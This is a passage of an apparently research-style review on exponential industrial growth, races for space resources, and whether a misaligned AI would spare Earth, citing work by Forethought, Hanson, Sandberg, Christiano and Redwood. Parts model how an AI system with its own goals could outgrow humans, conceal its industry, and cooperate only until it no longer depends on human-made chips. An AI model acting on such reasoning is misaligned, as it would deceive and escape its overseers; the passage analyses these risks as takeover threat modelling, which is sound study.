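The essay's case for a single country pulling ahead rests on growth that speeds up over time. In an ordinary exponential, a country that starts twice as large as another stays twice as large. But if AI lets a country turn its output into more workers, a larger economy may also grow at a faster rate. The essay illustrates this with

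Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate in this equation is always proportional to output. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.01 a year, so they initially grow at 2 and 1 per cent. The larger is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, 11 times after 45 and 51 times after 49. In year 50 the formula gives it infinite output, so the equation can apply only until something runs short.

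Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull ahead. The essay argues that this is achievable, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

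No country is self-sufficient. Chip-making, for example, depends on firms in several countries. But if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover its earlier output in under two years. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to negotiate better terms.

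Forethought takes the copying of technology more seriously. The leader has to invent each new machine, while others can buy one and take it apart. Competing American AI firms would also want to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who already have the workers and factories. German factories might then make the advanced robots, which would build the next generation there too. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

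How well rivals can keep up by copying depends on the leader's doubling time. If rivals need six months to copy a new design, a leader whose industry doubles every year grows by 41 per cent in that time, but one whose industry doubles every month grows 64-fold. Fast growth protects the leader unless AI speeds up copying as much as invention. Rivals with equally good AI might copy that quickly, but engineers working at human speed probably could not.

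Precedent is also a problem. If 51 of 100 equal parties joined together to leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. But the essay argues that a shared ideology, binding agreements or a national government could hold a group together. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. According to the essay, the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their current export controls on AI chips.

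A country could make an economic lead last by claiming resources that nobody yet holds. If its lead rests only on better technology, it will eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and others can then catch up. A country with 90 per cent of world output might therefore lose that share over time if everyone stayed on Earth, but keep it permanently if it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system before others did.

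### A company with nine months

The essay's single-company scenario shows how much depends on the doubling time. The company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor's AI catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

more than the $400 trillion or so that everyone else owns. At Forethought's own estimate of one doubling a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion even if nobody else invested anything.

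The deadline matters because the rest of the world would still have far more factories. Once others had equally good AI, they could build more machines than the company in each period, learn more from building them, and improve their designs faster. Forethought later revised the scenario so that the time before the deadline is counted from the end of a period of rapid improvement in AI software. The company would then have better AI when it began building, which makes very fast doubling more plausible. Its government would still have to allow a private firm to gain so much industrial and potentially military power.

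### Dismantling Mercury for a Dyson swarm

The best-known construction plan for a Dyson swarm, which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013, relies on a similar feedback loop. Solar collectors power machines that mine Mercury. Launchers throw the material into space, factories turn it into more collectors, and these power more mining. In the plan, the machines mine for 31 years and extract about 99 per cent of the material in the last four. The last collectors come into use about five years after mining ends.

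A rough calculation shows how quickly a solar collector made from Mercury's material could generate the energy used to produce it. Lifting a kilogram clear of Mercury takes at least 9.2 million joules. Suppose only a tenth of the available power goes into lifting and only half of the material ends up in collectors. Each kilogram of collector then takes about 185 million joules to produce. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector that is one third efficient produces about 3,000 watts. If it weighs a kilogram, it generates the energy used to produce it in about 17 hours.

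The main delay is therefore in construction. If it takes five years to turn mined rock into a working collector, one collector can supply the energy to mine material for about 2,600 more in that time. Starting with one square kilometre of collectors, this loop would mine enough for a complete swarm in about 28 years, close to the published figure. The stock doubles about every seven months on average. In steady exponential growth, the share produced in the last t years is

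1 − 2^(−t/D),

which for four years and a seven-month doubling time is 99 per cent. It is easy to mistake the five-year delay for the doubling time. If the stock doubled only every five years, 31 years would allow just six doublings, and such a small start would never become a swarm.

Those final years are also the least believable part of the plan. In the rough version, the collectors supply an average of about 2 × 10²³ watts to the work in the last year. If even 1 per cent of that became heat at Mercury's surface, the ground would have to reach more than 4,000 °C to radiate it away. Builders could do some of the processing in orbit or use many small asteroids instead, which have more surface for their mass, but they might also have to slow down. The published plan does not account for building refineries and other infrastructure, although very capable robots might need much less than five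 years to make a collector.

### Would rivals wait?

Exponential growth makes a late start expensive. Suppose a company spends $500 million on its first collectors, and a rival notices four years later, when the stock has grown eightyfold. At the same prices, the rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it at once. At that growth rate the stock doubles every 7.6 months, so after five years the cost would be about $120 billion.

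However, the rival does not have to match the full amount. With $20 billion, it would be one doubling, or 7.6 months, behind, and it might have cheaper designs by then. Production could limit it more than money, since there may not be enough factories and rockets to turn $40 billion into equipment in orbit within a few months.

Competitors who understood this arithmetic would try not to fall behind, so long gaps between equally capable rivals are unlikely to be deliberate. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could probably also build it on Earth. If that industry doubled annually, anyone who waited a year would forgo one doubling, equivalent to 30 years of economic growth at the recent historical pace.

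A gap could still open if one side got the necessary AI, chips or launch capacity first, or if others misunderstood what it was doing. In its early years, a Dyson swarm project could look like ordinary asteroid mining. With a seven-month doubling time, a swarm that was 0.1 per cent complete would be less than six years from completion and would already intercept about 20 billion times as much energy as humanity uses now.

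Industrial growth could settle the contest on Earth, around the Sun, or at other stars. One party might gain control of Earth through advanced AI and self-replicating machines. If nobody did, the contest could continue around the Sun, where a party that was weaker on Earth might take the lead by building in space sooner. Control of other stars would remain open only if several parties shared the Sun's energy, because a party that dominated the Sun could power its own starships and probably stop anyone else's. Distance may reduce this advantage, and a party may be tempted to attack a rival before it grows too strong.

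### When the competitor is an AI system with its own goals

The head-start formula applies to any owner of self-replicating machines. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that a superintelligent AI system able to act in the physical world could threaten humanity by competing for resources. He concludes that people have only a short time to develop space technology, and regards self-replication as the way to expand quickly enough. He doubts that systems based on today's language models could compete this way, because they don't learn by sensing and moving in the physical world.

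Unlike a leading country, an AI system with its own goals would start with almost nothing. Suppose it took over a lunar industry like the fifth generation in Metzger and colleagues' model, which uses 10¹⁵ joules of energy a year. People now use about 600,000 times as much. How long the system would take to catch up depends on how fast human industry grows.

| Growth of human energy use | Time for an industry that triples every year to catch up |
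|---|---|
| 1.7% a year, as in 2025 | about 12 years |
| Doubles every year | about 33 years |
| Triples every year | never |

In this example, people face the greatest danger if they leave self-replicating industry to a system they can't control while their own economy grows at its present pace. If they used obedient AI systems to run industry that grew equally fast, their far larger starting stock would keep them ahead until resources ran short.

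Several obstacles that keep a country from becoming dominant would be weaker for an AI system. It would have no voters who object to cutting off trade and no competing companies that want to sell its inventions abroad. Copies of the system with the same goals might also be less likely to split into factions, though copies trained or modified separately could develop different goals.

An AI system might also reinvest more of its output than people do. People want food, homes and leisure from their economy, while an AI system might postpone all consumption until it had finished expanding. Machines that can double every year if all their output goes into new machines take two years if half of it goes to consumers. Even with identical technology, the human share of resources would then shrink. People could avoid this by consuming less of their output for a time, which would be easier in a rich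 economy than a poor one.

But people would decide how the first machines worked. Ellery (2022) proposes storing a replicator's programs in a form it cannot alter, using error-correcting codes to prevent accidental changes, and limiting how many times it can copy itself. These measures could keep a simple mining robot following its instructions, but they offer less protection against a capable AI system that runs the factory and can design new robots without the copying limit.

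Incomplete closure would give people another form of control. Like an orbital data centre, an industry that relied on Earth for chips could not run for long without new shipments. An AI system that understood this would have reason to cooperate until it could make chips itself, so good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

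## How distance and travel time shape the contest

Distance favours whoever reaches a resource first, because the first arrival can build while rivals are still travelling. This delay rarely matters on Earth, where a ship can cross any ocean within weeks, but a trip through space can last longer than a fast-growing industry takes to double in size.

### Travel times, signal delays and fuel

Distance in kilometres is a poor guide to how hard a place in space is to reach, because a ship coasts most of the way and needs its engines mainly to change speed at the start and end. Engineers add up these changes in velocity because the total determines how much fuel the ship must carry. The table gives round figures for low-fuel trips, based on orbital mechanics. For the nearest star, it uses a speed of 1 per cent of the speed of light, which Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating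 probes*, thinks engineers could reach within a few hundred years.

| Destination | One-way trip | One-way signal delay | Velocity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | about 10 minutes | a few thousandths of a second | 9.4 km/s from the ground |
| Surface of the Moon | 3 to 5 days | 1.3 seconds | 6 km/s from low orbit |
| Easiest near-Earth asteroids | months to over a year | seconds to about 20 minutes | 4 to 6 km/s from low orbit |
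| Orbit around Mars | 8.5 months | 3 to 22 minutes | 5.7 km/s from low orbit |
| Ceres, in the asteroid belt | 15.5 months | 15 to 31 minutes | 10 km/s from low orbit |
| Nearest star | about 420 years | 4.2 years | 6,000 km/s to speed up and stop |

Reaching low orbit from Earth takes a larger change of velocity than continuing from there to the Moon, an easily reached asteroid or Mars. A party that already has industry in space can avoid launching from Earth. The route to Mars that needs the least fuel opens only about every 26 months, when the planets line up, though a ship with more fuel can leave at other times or travel faster.

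### Why machines travel better than people

A person needs roughly five kilograms of oxygen, food and drinking water a day. A return trip to Mars on the schedule that uses the least propellant takes about 970 days, including the wait on Mars for the planets to line up again. Without recycling, four people would need about 19 tonnes of supplies, plus a cabin and radiation shielding. Recycling reduces the supplies but adds equipment. By comparison, the whole first shipment in Metzger and colleagues' plan for a lunar industry weighs about 7.7 tonnes.

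People also usually want to come home. The fuel this takes follows from the rocket equation:

mass at departure ÷ mass on arrival = e^(velocity change ÷ exhaust speed).

If returning from the surface of Mars takes 6 kilometres per second and the exhaust leaves the engine at 3.7 kilometres per second, a ship would need about four tonnes of fuel on Mars for every tonne that gets back. A machine can stay where it lands, and it can switch itself off during the trip, whether that lasts eight months or four centuries.

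*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s. That now looks high for trips near the Sun. SpaceX's planned satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes and carry a rack of chips that can do roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ simple operations a second, within the range Restrepo gives for a brain. But solar panels don't work between the stars, so a probe there would need a reactor, and its chips would have to survive centuries of radiation.

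Longer trips also require machines that decide more for themselves. Hein and Baxter point out that when today's probes meet something new, they wait for orders from Earth. Signals between Earth and a Mars rover make the round trip in less than an hour, but a probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply. Its owners would have to let it choose its own methods, and might not learn for years that it had begun to pursue goals they never intended.

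Barlow proposes keeping distant machines under direction by having each colony of probes report to the colony that founded it. The nearest colonies would ask Earth every hundred years whether to continue, and would stop making probes if nobody answered for a thousand years. He responds to the fear that copying errors would produce dangerous machines by arguing that exploring the Galaxy would take about 4 × 10¹¹ replications, far fewer than the 10¹⁶ or so cell divisions in a human lifetime. Some cell divisions lead to cancer, however, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. It also concerns accidental errors, and has little bearing on an AI system that rewrites its instructions on purpose.

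### Growth during the trip

A rival that is already at the destination keeps building while others travel, so a trip of length τ works like an extra head start. If the rival's industry doubles every D, it grows in that time by a factor of

2^(τ/D).

What matters is the ratio of travel time to doubling time.

| Delay | Growth if the rival doubles yearly | Growth if the rival doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
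| Trip to the Moon, 3 days | 1.006 times | 1.07 times |
| Trip to Mars, 8.5 months | 1.6 times | about 360 times |
| Trip to Ceres, 15.5 months | 2.4 times | about 46,000 times |
| Missed launch window for Mars, 26 months | 4.5 times | 67 million times |

If industry doubles once a year, as in NASA's lunar factory study, a party that reaches Mars late by the length of one trip can still catch up by bringing more equipment. If industry doubles every month, it probably cannot, and a party that missed a launch window would have no realistic chance if its rival could actually sustain that growth.

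The largest figures soon run into physical limits. Suppose the rival's factory on Mars starts with 100 tonnes of machinery and one megawatt of power. After 26 monthly doublings, it would use 67 trillion watts, about three and a half times as much as humanity uses now. At an average of 25 watts per square metre, its solar panels would cover 2.7 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Argentina. Less than six months later, they would cover all of Mars.

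A shortage of imported parts could stop the factory much sooner. Suppose it can make 99 per cent of its machinery by mass and arrives with 100 tonnes of the parts it cannot make. Those parts are enough for 10,000 tonnes of machinery. With monthly doubling, the factory would grow about a hundredfold in under seven months and then have to wait for ships from Earth, which mostly arrive 26 months apart. Long trips therefore hold back an industry that still relies on Earth, even though they protect an independent one.

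### How distance weakens an attack

The economist Kenneth Boulding called the effect of distance on military power the loss-of-strength gradient. In his model, a state is strongest at home and grows weaker the farther away it fights (Pickering, 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*). If state A is stronger than state B even on B's own territory, B's survival depends on A's restraint. But two states with very unequal total strength can be equally strong at some point between them, as an article in Military Strategy Magazine points out.

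For example, suppose A has a strength of 100, B has a strength of 20, and they are ten units apart. If each loses 5 points of strength per unit of distance from home, A reaches B's home with a strength of 50 and can defeat B. If each loses 9 points per unit, A arrives with only 10, and B can hold out.

Fast industrial growth makes the gradient steeper. Suppose strength is proportional to industry, and an attacking force cannot build anything on the way. Its strength relative to its target then falls by a factor of 2^(τ/D) during the trip, where τ is the travel time and D is the time the target's industry takes to double. On the 8.5-month trip to Mars, this leaves 61 per cent of the force's initial relative strength if the target doubles yearly and less than 0.3 per cent if it doubles monthly. People who discovered an AI system with its own goals building on Mars would see what it was doing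 within 22 minutes, but anything they sent to stop it might arrive far too weak. People on Mars would have the same protection from an attacker on Earth only if their own industry grew as fast.

Pickering tested ten measures of distance between states against records of wars from 1946 to 2001, and concluded that distance still matters for conflict. Those wars took place on one planet between slowly growing economies, so they support Boulding's general idea but not the figures for Mars. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends his model and tests it in an experiment, in which higher fixed costs of entering a conflict made exclusive territories more likely. The fixed cost of sending a force to another planet would be high at first, so one party might hold the region around Earth and another the region around Mars. That cost would become less of an obstacle as their industries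 grew.

### Warning and concealment

A defender on Mars who was watching for an approaching ship could have months of warning. A laser beam would give no warning, because it would arrive at the same moment as the first sign of its firing.

Waste heat limits how long a large industry can stay hidden. A one-megawatt factory gives off about as much heat as a dark rock 30 metres across at Earth's distance from the Sun, and astronomers have not yet found most rocks of that size. They could hardly miss an industry that used as much power as humanity, which would glow in the infrared like an asteroid 130 kilometres across. But an industry that doubled every month would grow from the first size to the second in only about two years, or 24 doublings.

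Observers also cannot tell an industry's purpose just by seeing it, since an early Dyson swarm could look like asteroid mining. Thin solar collectors are hard to see at all when edge-on. This uncertainty would make it harder for rivals to trust agreements that limit what each side builds.

### Whether space favours attack or defence

Satellites and solar collectors are fragile, and anyone can predict their paths. Even small objects in space do great damage because they move so fast. At ten kilometres per second, a one-kilogram object has about twelve times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. These facts favour the attacker, especially early on, when each side has only a few valuable installations.

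A mature industry would be easier to defend. Its owner could spread it over millions of collectors and repair them using nearby sunlight and material, while an attacker would have to send everything from far away. An attacker at another star would also have to aim using old information. From 100 light years away, it would see the target as it was a century ago, and even if it attacked with a beam of light, it would wait two centuries to learn the result.

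An attacker that wants resources must capture them intact. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) assumes that nobody can profitably seize resources another party holds, because the owner could destroy them first. The threat of destruction would not deter an attacker that wanted only to remove a future danger.

No one has fought a war in deep space, so these arguments rest on physics and guesses about technology. They are also part of a wider dispute about whether settling space would make people safer. An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settlement could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the same argument, calls its picture of universal conflict largely flawed.

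### Positions that control access

A party could gain an advantage by controlling the route to resources instead of fighting over them. Everyone who leaves Earth today depends on a few launch sites and must pass through low orbit. Governments are paying more attention to the military side of space. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* notes that six countries, including the United States, India and Japan, issued new or updated military space documents in the previous year.

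Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether debris in low orbit could block the route to space. It estimates that debris now threatens only about one launch in two million, because a rocket crosses the crowded region in minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. A chain reaction of accidental collisions could make satellites very expensive to operate, but would probably not stop ships from leaving Earth.

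Forethought is more concerned about a party that first built a self-sufficient base elsewhere and then deliberately blocked everyone still on Earth from leaving. If it succeeded, it could claim the rest of the solar system without competition. But others would probably notice the preparations and could intervene or launch their own craft in time. Better shielding might also keep the route open. Forethought thinks agreements against such acts would be fairly easy to monitor, though it describes its analysis as rough.

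An industry on the Moon would have an advantage in any such contest, because the same energy can launch far more material from the Moon than from Earth.

Orbits close to the Sun offer another kind of control, because collectors there can intercept light before it reaches collectors farther out. A few collectors would cast only brief shadows, since objects nearer the Sun orbit faster. A large swarm could keep others permanently in the shade, and rivals might respond by building even closer in. Heat would limit how close they could build. A flat, dark panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides reaches about 60 °C at Earth's distance, 260 °C at Mercury's and 770 °C at a tenth of Earth's. The party with the most heat-resistant equipment could build closest to the Sun, and might then control how much light reaches everyone else.

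### Why scarcity returns

Even if nobody blocks the way, the speed of light limits how fast supply can grow. If a frontier moves outward in all directions at speed v, then after time t it encloses a volume of

(4/3)πv³t³.

If matter is spread evenly and ships travel at a constant speed, the amount within reach after t years grows with the cube of t, so its annual growth rate is 3/t. That is 3 per cent after a century, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. This rate does not depend on the ships' speed, so faster ships bring more matter within reach but cannot stop percentage growth from slowing.

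Stars are not spread evenly, which makes the slowdown worse. Barlow models the Galaxy as a disc about 1,000 light years thick. Once the frontier has crossed this thickness, it can spread only sideways, so the volume it has reached grows with the square of time.

Demand growing at any constant percentage rate eventually overtakes such a supply. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7 per cent a year, human energy use would equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,800 years. Even if people could expand at the speed of light and immediately use the full output of every star they reached, demand would exceed supply after about 3,000 years. This estimate is based on Barlow's count of about 15,000 stars within 100 light years. It assumes that stars are equally common farther out and that each is as bright as the Sun, which is generous. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal the Sun's output in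 44 years and exceed the output of all reachable stars after 55.

Greater efficiency would delay the shortage. People may also eventually have all the energy they want, and an AI system with a satiable goal would stop seeking more once it met that goal. But one party with insatiable demand is enough to bring scarcity back for everyone who shares its supply.

### A frontier that burns what it finds

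*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models many groups competing at such a frontier. Ships, called "seeds", land at "oases" such as stars, build industry there and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights over places no one has reached. The colonists' values vary enough, and the process lasts long enough, for the fastest expanders to come to dominate the leading edge.

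Let N be the number of seeds that each colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip on average. Each colony then founds N/A new colonies. If this ratio were above 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could give up part of their growth to leave earlier or fly farther, and their descendants would pull ahead of the others. Competition continues in this way until

N/A = 1.

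If each colony launches a million seeds, 999,999 fail on average. Nearly everything the colonies build for expansion is lost between the stars, and the number of colonies at the leading edge does not grow.

Behind the leading edge, each generation stays longer at its oasis before moving on. Colonists still have little interest in resources that produce growth slowly, so they leave much of what they pass unused. The model also predicts that colonists would not leave the solar system in large numbers until growth within it had begun to slow. If that is right, parties would probably contest the Sun and planets before they raced for other stars.

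Hanson's result depends on a lack of coordination, as he acknowledges. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. The 1998 model also assumes fixed technology and ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend.

Another objection is that wasteful colonists may have only a small advantage in speed. A group that wanted to create happy lives could send out equally fast ships and use the resources behind the frontier to support those lives. It would have to postpone this goal at the frontier, but most of its territory would eventually lie far behind the frontier.

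### Races between a few large groups

Sandberg's model leads to much less waste, mainly because his ships travel very far between stops. This means fewer generations of colonists, so the fastest types have fewer chances to outcompete the rest. Dust and radiation also destroy ships that travel too close to the speed of light, so a group that has reached the highest safe speed gains little from extra fuel. Sandberg finds that reaching that speed takes few resources compared with what an expanding group can collect.

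In his simplest race, the richer group takes everything. Suppose a group can convert matter perfectly into energy, turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them. The probes reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. A group that puts 80 per cent of its resources into probes reaches 60 per cent of light speed. A group with twice the resources can build the same probes with only 40 per cent of what it has, and they reach 92 per cent of light speed. It arrives first everywhere, so a modest lead within the solar system could become total control beyond it.

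A poorer group can still win if the richer one makes a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies directly to a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but by collecting resources from nearby stars first, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by doing the same. A group that leaves later can also arrive first if engines are improving. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of light speed takes about 420 years to reach the nearest star, so a ship twice as fast can leave up to 210 years later and still get there first.

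Self-replicating probes would let almost any advanced group expand through space. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, assumes that expansion requires only a single probe able to copy itself. In his model, expanding civilisations appear at random and grow like bubbles in a boiling liquid. He argues that even if most advanced civilisations did not expand, the few that did would control nearly everything. He suggests that such an expansion could begin by accident, when people switch on a self-improving AI system with a crude goal that gives it no reason to stop at its home planet.

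Olson assumes that all expanding civilisations have reached the limits of technology, so none can take what another holds. If attackers could take settled regions, arriving first would be worth less. The argument that a few expanders end up with nearly everything also applies within a single civilisation, where one group or AI system might expand while the rest chose not to. Sandberg warns that groups separated by great distances could no longer enforce agreements on one another, so they would need to agree on basic rules before they left.

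## Whether abundance in space would lead AI systems to leave Earth alone

People need air, water and soil, while machines that run on sunlight get more of it in orbit. Some writers therefore expect people and AI systems to settle in different places and stop competing.

### Separate places for people and machines

One version of this idea comes from ecology. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a flask with the same food, and one died out. Under the general rule, called competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, applies the rule to AI systems. Developers copy the designs that perform well and discard the others, so selection can favour systems that gain more resources even if no system has a purpose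 of its own. On Earth, crops and solar panels would compete for sunny land.

Competing species can both survive by living in different places. Trees usually shade out grass, but grass gets full light above the treeline, where trees cannot grow. Bardi expects a similar boundary between people and AI systems. Solar panels do poorly in wet tropical forests, under monsoon cloud and above about 60 degrees of latitude. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of Earth's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. AI systems would take the deserts and, above all, space.

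People would not fare especially well under this division. Chips need copper, gold, gallium and many other metals. Geological processes on Earth have concentrated these metals into ores, and Bardi expects AI systems to mine whatever ores people have left. A smaller human population might then live by farming and recycling the ruins of today's cities.

The comparison with trees also has a weakness, because trees cannot live above the treeline, while a solar panel in northern Norway still works but produces less power. Bardi accepts that machines could cover such land, but expects them to use their limited minerals where sunlight is strongest. An owner who could make panels cheaply from ordinary rock would not face that limit and would gain from covering the less sunny land too.

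*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on economic grounds that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, would separate from the human economy. The author expects such a system to want mostly things that people have no use for, and to move to orbital platforms, the deep ocean or asteroids. The author thinks fighting people for materials would take far more resources than collecting the same materials elsewhere. People would go on trading food, care and crafts with one another, and to their distant descendants it might seem as if superintelligence had never happened. The author sees the greatest danger in trying to force a superintelligence to stay in the human economy.

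One reader objected that a system starting on Earth would find anything on Earth easier to reach than asteroids. Another suggested that a young superintelligence might block Earth's sunlight for "a year or ten" to gain the computing power it needed to manage without Earth. The author agrees that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and thinks separation could fail if resources ran short early on, if something irreplaceable existed only where people live, or if the system's goals required things that people value. The author considers all three unlikely, but an early shortage is hard to rule out because a new space industry would depend on Earth's mines and factories.

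### Why plenty elsewhere may not protect Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the size of the solar system would not make Earth safe. Someone with $100 billion who gave a stranger $45 would lose the same fraction of their wealth as the owner of a Dyson swarm would lose by letting Earth have its sunlight, yet most strangers never get the $45. The gift depends on the owner wanting to make it, and an AI system that wanted to keep people alive could do so in a much smaller solar system. People could trade for the sunlight, but only if they could offer something that the system valued more than the light and couldn't get elsewhere using fewer resources.

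Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that a system need not choose between the Sun and Earth's plants and animals, because it can use both. If it is indifferent to people, it will take anything that yields more energy than it takes to collect. This is also the condition for a cheap lunch in the region model. Soares recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning the living matter on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for a day. For all of Earth's land, that would be roughly 70 years of human energy use at the present rate, but only about a ten-thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. That energy would hardly matter to a system that owned a Dyson swarm, but it might matter to one that had only just gained control of a few power stations.

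Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they claim that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than people at everything. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* reports that they also argue that waste heat or industrial by-products alone would make Earth uninhabitable, even without malice.

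### What sparing Earth would cost

An AI system that spared Earth would give up some light, some rock and some time.

Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so letting it keep its sunlight costs at least that much. Getting close to this minimum would be difficult. Seen from Earth, the Sun is a disc and not a point, so a gap in the swarm has to be wide enough to show the whole disc. At Mercury's distance, the gap needs a radius of about

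696,000 × (1 − 0.387) ≈ 427,000 kilometres,

where 696,000 kilometres is the Sun's radius and 0.387 is Mercury's distance from the Sun as a fraction of Earth's. Such a gap takes up about 14 millionths of a sphere at that distance. It must also follow Earth around the Sun, while collectors at Mercury's distance complete an orbit every 88 days. The collectors could steer around the gap, or the builders could leave a permanently empty band along the plane of Earth's orbit, which would take up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through and missed Earth.

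These figures assume that the Sun stays intact. *on eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy in its mass. A system that wanted this mass would give up nearly all of it by leaving the Sun alone. It could take the Sun apart and light Earth with lamps. Lighting Earth this way for five billion years would use a few parts in 100 billion of the energy released by fusing the Sun's hydrogen. However, the system would have to build and maintain the lamps, and give Earth something else to orbit.

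Leaving Earth's rock alone would be a bigger sacrifice, because Earth holds about half of the solid matter in the inner solar system. The separation post correctly gives Earth's share of the whole solar system's mass as 0.0003 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of that mass is the Sun. Gravity gives Earth some protection at first. Taking the planet apart would require at least 2.2 × 10³² joules, or about 370 billion years of human energy use at today's rate. Per kilogram, this is about seven times as much as for Mercury. But the total is only about a week of the Sun's output, so the owner of a complete swarm would have enough energy to do it.

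Sparing Earth could also slow a system's growth. If it has to start with a fraction 1/k of the machinery it could otherwise have used, and its machinery doubles every D, the delay is

D × log₂ k.

For example, if a system starts with a 100-tonne factory on the Moon instead of 100,000 tonnes of machinery on Earth, k is 1,000. The delay is about ten years if the machinery doubles every year, or about ten months if it doubles every month.

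A very patient system would lose little in ten years. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a ship that leaves now at almost the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are currently within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay reduces this distance by about one light year. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is about

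3 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A ten-year delay would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about 2 parts in a billion. The same delay could matter far more to a system with different goals or with rivals.

| What the system wants | Cost of sparing Earth |
|---|---|
| The Sun's light, with the smallest possible loss | 4.5 parts in ten billion |
| The Sun's light, with a permanently empty band | up to 0.7% |
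| Solid matter in the inner solar system | about half |
| As many galaxies as possible, with a ten-year delay | about 2 parts in a billion |
| Early results, discounted by 5% a year, with a ten-year delay | 39% |
| Unclaimed resources, in a race with an equal rival that accepts no delay, if both double yearly | its share falls from 50% to 0.1% |

### Whether slight concern for people would be enough

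In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI system's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thinks keeping Earth livable would delay the system's growth by "more like a month than a year". A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on goals they care about only a little. Christiano expects training to give AI systems a messy mixture of preferences, so he sees no good reason to be confident that they would not care about people at all.

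Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives similar figures. It estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth as a whole would take more resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI systems could eventually reach. A system with only slight concern for people might instead destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might use about a trillionth of those resources.

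A one-month delay is optimistic if industry doubles only once a year, because a delay that short would mean giving up just 6 per cent of the starting machinery. The estimate is more plausible if industry doubles much faster, or if the system can use most of Earth's industry without killing people. But even a ten-year delay would matter so little to a patient system that the argument still works.

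The argument that AI systems would leave Earth alone because space has abundant resources fails for an impatient system, and it can fail when several systems are racing for those resources. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. A few days' delay would make little difference to the total resources the systems could eventually gain, but it could decide which system got most of them. Redwood Research adds that a system might never get around to keeping people alive because it is such a minor priority, as human organisations often neglect things they would like to do even when those things would take little effort.

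The essay estimates about an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have at least slight motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that this motivation would not be enough. That gives people roughly a 70 per cent chance of being spared for this reason during industrial expansion. After allowing for other motives and for deaths in the takeover itself, the essay estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. The essay makes clear that these figures are guesses. One reader who found the reasoning sensible thought there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI system would care even a little.

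Soares thinks making an AI system care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it good goals. He also doubts that slight concern would protect actual people. Humans who wanted to preserve nature might change it to stop wild animals suffering, and an AI system that liked something about humans might similarly replace them with a version it preferred. In the four-bit example, the agent that cared most about the people's region likewise rewrote the pattern they liked. But neither argument shows what kind of concern real training would produce, which is the main point on which Soares and Christiano disagree.

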